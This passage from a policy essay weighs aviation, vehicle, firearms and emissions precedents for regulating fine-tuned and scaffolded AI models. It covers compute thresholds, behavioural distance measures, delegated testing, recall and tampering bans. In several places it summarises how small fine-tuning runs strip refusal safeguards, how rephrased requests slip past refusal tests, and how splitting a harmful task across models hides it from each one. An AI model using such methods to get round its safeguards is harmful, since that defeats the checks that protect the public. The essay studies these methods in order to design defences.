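Whole-model approval fits hosted fine-tuning best, because the developer can test each altered model before the customer uses it and can automate the tests for thousands of customers. When a customer builds a scaffold around a hosted model, only the customer sees the whole system, so the customer has to test it. Requiring approval for scaffolds is realistic for a limited set of sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, but not for every program that calls a model. People who hold the weights themselves can run an altered model without asking anyone, so the requirement would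 affect only those willing to apply.

### Can training compute separate major changes from minor ones?

A regulator cannot examine every change, so any approval system needs a way to exclude the trivial ones. Aviation's test would require predicting the effect of fine-tuning, which nobody can do reliably, so a measurable quantity such as training compute is an attractive alternative.

Williams and colleagues propose that any such criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive.

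Compute does fairly well on these tests for deciding which base models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that training compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs. It also identifies a drawback of fixed thresholds, which cover more models every year, and gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. About 20 models exceeded that threshold in early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which also quotes a warning that developers may design models to fall just below a threshold without making them less dangerous.

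Compute does not work as a proxy for the risk of a modification. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, compromised its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two more experiments, one that used roughly 100 examples and another that cost under $200 on a model with 70 billion weights.

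A rough calculation shows how far such a change is from the Commission's one-third threshold. For a given model, the share of the original compute is roughly:

share = tokens used in fine-tuning ÷ tokens used in original training

Suppose a modifier trains a model on 100 examples of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each and goes through them ten times, for a total of 500,000 tokens. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the modifier's share of that is 0.00000005. The threshold is nearly seven million times higher. A threshold low enough to cover this change would also cover almost every hospital, bank or hobbyist that fine-tunes a model on ordinary data.

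Some techniques can change a model's behaviour substantially with negligible compute. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, point to knowledge editing, which alters particular facts a model has stored, and activation steering, which changes its internal signals while it runs.

A very large training run is therefore good evidence that a change is major, just as the FAA's guidance treats a weight increase above 10 percent as significant, but a small run is no evidence that a change is minor.

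### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could measure the altered model's behaviour directly. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, warn that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They leave the threshold to policymakers but propose a way to measure the distance. A tester scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences:

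distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

Suppose a base model scores 3, 4, 2 and 5. One modifier raises the first score by 1, to 4, and a later one raises the third by 1.5, to 3.5, so the final model is 2.5 away from the original. If the threshold were 2, neither change would cross it alone, but the total would. The FAA similarly adds successive increases in an aircraft's weight. The sum equals the distance from the original only if later changes do not reverse earlier ones.

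A serious gap in the method is that a model that has lost its refusals may be exactly as able as before, so its distance from the original could be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a change in a model's tendencies can change its risk while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring this to future work. They also know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can alter behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon.

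A more promising dividing line is whether the modifier changed the safeguards. Williams and colleagues consider this easy to measure and a relatively good proxy for some risks, though it may be too strict. An authority could combine it with tables of classified examples like the FAA's. For example, the tables might classify fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts as minor if it leaves refusal scores intact, and training on detailed virology protocols as major.

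A developer could also agree on permitted changes beforehand. Afdideh and colleagues describe an American example, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers specify future modifications. But audits have repeatedly found that the submissions omit technical details needed to judge the changes.

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can see the data, the compute and the altered model, so it can classify the change well. Classifying a hosted scaffold depends on which tools and documents the model can reach. Hacker and Holweg distinguish a system that searches an ordinary company archive from one that searches a nuclear oversight agency's files, although neither uses any training compute. When the modifier holds the weights privately, it classifies the change itself, and nobody checks unless the model becomes public.

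Lawyers also disagree about what is being classified. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the AI Act does not clearly define what counts as a model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, adds that it can be hard to identify the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agentic ones (those that carry out tasks through a series of actions). A rule that refers to changes in safeguards avoids some of these problems because it can apply whether the change was to the model or to the software around it.

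### Data from the original developer

An aircraft modifier can reconstruct the manufacturer's safety evidence by measurement, but someone who fine-tunes an AI model cannot do the same with the developer's evidence, because they cannot tell from the weights what the developer tested or which training made the model refuse requests.

The European aviation rule, which ties the use of a manufacturer's data to continuing cooperation, is a better precedent than the American one. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to give a modifier its refusal tests, their results and a contact for problems. This would work when the developer knows who is asking and the modifier can use the data.

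Both conditions are easy to meet for hosted fine-tuning, where the developer can run the tests itself. A company building a hosted scaffold needs less information about the weights and more about how the developer obtained its results, including which tools the model had and how long it could work.

People who download open weights need the tests most, but developers have some reason not to publish those tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A detailed account of how a developer trained its safeguards might also help them. A developer could publish a modest refusal test for everyone and release the more sensitive material only to modifiers whose identity it has checked.

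### Instructions passed to later makers

Besides supplying data, the chassis maker uses the incomplete vehicle document to tell the next builder which of its assurances still hold. This works because the chassis maker can roughly predict what that builder will do. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers similarly set out safe operating limits. They compare this to the US requirement that food additive makers give food producers directions for staying within the legal limits.

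An AI version could borrow the three kinds of statement from the vehicle document:

- The description of the original training data still holds if nobody trains the model further.
- The results on harmful requests hold under stated conditions, such as unaltered weights and working filters.
- The developer makes no claim about the model's behaviour when it controls industrial equipment.

For hosted scaffolds, this document could be quite informative. The weights stay the same, so the developer can test common arrangements of tools and publish the conditions under which its results apply. For fine-tuning, the document would often have to state that the safety results no longer hold. This is still useful because a modifier who reads it cannot reasonably assume that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves the safeguards intact.

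Instructions help only people who want to follow them, such as a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model. They don't stop a private user from removing the safeguards.

### Delegated approval

Competent designees can help an authority that has too few inspectors, provided the authority tests their work. The Santa Barbara Aerospace case shows the risk of a regulator relying on a designee's own description of a project.

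For hosted fine-tuning, the developer is the natural designee because it has the model, the tests and the staff. But it also earns money when customers fine-tune, so it has a reason to pass doubtful models. An authority could guard against this by repeating the tests on a random sample of models. As with repeated training runs, 59 rechecks without a mistake would be good evidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. This would resemble the FAA's comparison of its own checks with Boeing's on finished aircraft, provided that every model went through the same tests.

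Hosted scaffolds vary more, so a single set of tests would miss a lot. An independent laboratory that understands hospitals could test a medical scaffold, though the Swissair case suggests it should also check how the system behaves when something else has gone wrong.

No designee can examine a model that its owner keeps private. But if the modifier uploads it to a public repository, the site's operator can test the weights without the modifier's cooperation. Automated refusal tests would be cheaper than expert review and more informative than the model cards that many modifiers fill out themselves and publish.

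### Correcting every copy

A fleet-wide correction, like the order that restricted the converted 747s, requires a register of modified products, continuing authority over them and someone who can work out what the correction should be.

Hosted fine-tuning meets these conditions better than aviation does. The developer has a list of the altered models and can withdraw or replace them on its own servers, without waiting for an owner to visit a workshop. It still has the weights if the customer goes out of business. The main practical risk is that a corrected base model may behave differently after the same fine-tuning, so the developer would have to test each replacement.

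A hosted scaffold is harder to correct because a customer cut off by one developer can connect it to another company's model or to an open-weight model. An order about a dangerous scaffold therefore has to go to the company that runs it, with the model developers as a fallback.

No register exists for private weights. A partial substitute is the EU rule that food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product and which business they passed it to. Williams and colleagues suggest adapting this to AI by having modifiers record the original model and their changes. A modifier can usually name the base model, but the person who published that model may not know who downloaded it. A corrected version would reach only those who chose to install it, as was the case with comma.ai's free driving software for cars.

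### Treating the removal tool as the weapon

American law makes a conversion device illegal even without a gun. The AI equivalent would be a ban on tools for stripping safeguards, such as training examples written for that purpose or a small add-on file of weights that stops a model from refusing requests.

The firearms rule depends on the part having a single function with no lawful civilian use, and AI tools rarely meet that condition. Developers use examples of harmful requests to train refusals, and researchers remove safeguards to study the risks. A ban limited to tools designed "solely and exclusively" to remove safeguards would not cover most of these tools, and a broader ban would restrict legitimate research.

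Tools for removing a model's safeguards are also easy to make. If ten examples can weaken the safeguards, a person who cannot find a banned data set can write another. Firearm conversion devices are cheap, but each one has to be manufactured and delivered, which gives police something to seize.

The approach is more convincing when the altered model has only one purpose. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. As with a conversion device, an authority would not need to assess how well the model worked or wait for someone to use it. The law could apply even to a copy on a private computer, although it would still be hard to find.

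Developers that host fine-tuning can refuse data known to remove safeguards, but some customers will disguise it. A similar ban adds little for hosted scaffolds, because the same software for passing messages between models can serve lawful or harmful purposes.

### A design duty on the base model

California's convertible-pistol law regulates the original product because the people who convert the pistols are hard to find. This approach makes sense if the maker can remove the hazard without ruining the product and a test can show that the change works.

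Hacker and Holweg make an economic argument for placing duties on the original developers of general-purpose models. One developer can often prevent a risk more cheaply than a thousand downstream companies, each with only partial knowledge of the model. The argument is stronger for open weights, because the developer loses real control over them once it publishes them.

Refusal training alone would not satisfy a serious design duty, because a few dozen examples can undo it within minutes, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding that Gomes cites. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more promising because it leaves less in the model to unlock. But it may deprive lawful users of some useful knowledge, an objection similar to the one gun owners raise.

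The best existing candidate for a test is the worst-case fine-tuning that Wallace and colleagues tried on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. A regulator could require any developer of powerful open weights to do this testing and have outsiders repeat part of it. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers might be exempt if the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, so a strict duty on one company could relieve thousands of others of theirs.

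Among the older mechanisms, a design duty comes closest to reaching privately held weights. Like California's law, though, it does nothing about products already in circulation. A modifier may also be able to put missing knowledge back through fine-tuning or a scaffold that supplies documents, and a developer in a country without the duty can publish a model that lacks the required precautions. The duty is less important for hosted models, because their developers keep their filters in place and can close accounts, but these developers should still test with good tools because customers will build scaffolds.

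### A tampering ban with a route for tested changes

An AI version of the emissions rules would prohibit knowingly removing a model's safeguards but accept a modification if tests show that the safeguards still work. The base model's refusal results could set the standard for those tests, as the limits on a vehicle's emissions label do for a modified vehicle.

Modifiers could keep their evidence for inspection instead of waiting for approval, as the EPA allows. A second exception, like the one for repairs, would let a researcher remove safeguards in a restricted environment. The rule should cover everyone. Williams and colleagues warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the prohibited fine-tuning if a law restricted only the original developer's training data.

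Emissions regulators enforce a measurable limit on a fairly small number of sellers. Refusal tests are a weaker measure than exhaust tests, because a model may refuse a fixed list of requests but comply when someone phrases them differently. The authority would need to vary the requests and keep some secret.

In hosted fine-tuning, the developer could run the test automatically and reject any model that scores more than a set margin below the base model. The ban could also apply to operators of hosted scaffolds who split a harmful task among several models so that none recognises the harm. Intent would be harder to prove in that case, because splitting tasks is a normal way to build scaffolds.

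For open weights, the ban would let an authority bring cases against people who publish or sell models stripped of their safeguards. The eBay judgment suggests the ban needs careful drafting, because a rule against "selling" might not cover a site that hosts files for free. Someone who strips a model at home and tells nobody would stay out of reach until something else drew attention, just as EPA seldom hears about a truck owner who removes the filters in his own garage.

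### Software copies freely, and no standard defines a safe general-purpose model

One objection applies to all of these comparisons: aircraft are large, registered and expensive to copy, while anyone can duplicate a model and send it abroad in an afternoon. Aircraft also have a known purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models have no "intended purpose", so the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification to a high-risk system does not carry over to them. An inspector cannot certify a modified model without a defined purpose or an agreed level of safety.

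The second half of the objection holds for an AI type certificate but not for narrower rules. EPA limits particular pollutants from trucks without judging whether a truck is good for the world overall. An authority could likewise start with a few hazards that testers already examine, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and require that a modification not increase them by more than a stated margin. Such a standard would leave out most of the ways a model can go wrong, including bad medical advice, but it would give modifiers something definite to test.

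Free copying matters less while the developer keeps the weights, because customers receive only the model's answers. In the EU, sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers might similarly vet people who want to make significant modifications. Customers have got past such checks, but the developer can still withdraw the altered model afterwards.

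Repositories are the other control point. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, which is too many for people to examine individually. A site of that size could test the most downloaded models and any that openly advertise missing safeguards, and remove those that fail. Modifiers want other people to find their work, so a large site has some influence over them.

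Gomes replies that if the main sites become too strict, users may turn to informal channels or foreign providers that regulators cannot see. Much of his evidence comes from related problems, such as the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of AI chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many would leave a repository that only tested its models and removed the worst. The risk is greater with a general ban on open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites a 2024 US government report which found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended building the capacity to monitor them instead.

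Gomes proposes building controls into future AI chips, which could record large training runs, verify where the most capable models are running and lose some functions if they stopped checking in with an authority. This could provide the register that private weights lack. But chips already in use would remain outside the system for years, and a log of large training runs would miss the small modifications that Gomes considers most dangerous. He also suggests limiting the computing that unverified hardware may do, but the limit would have to be very low to stop these modifications.
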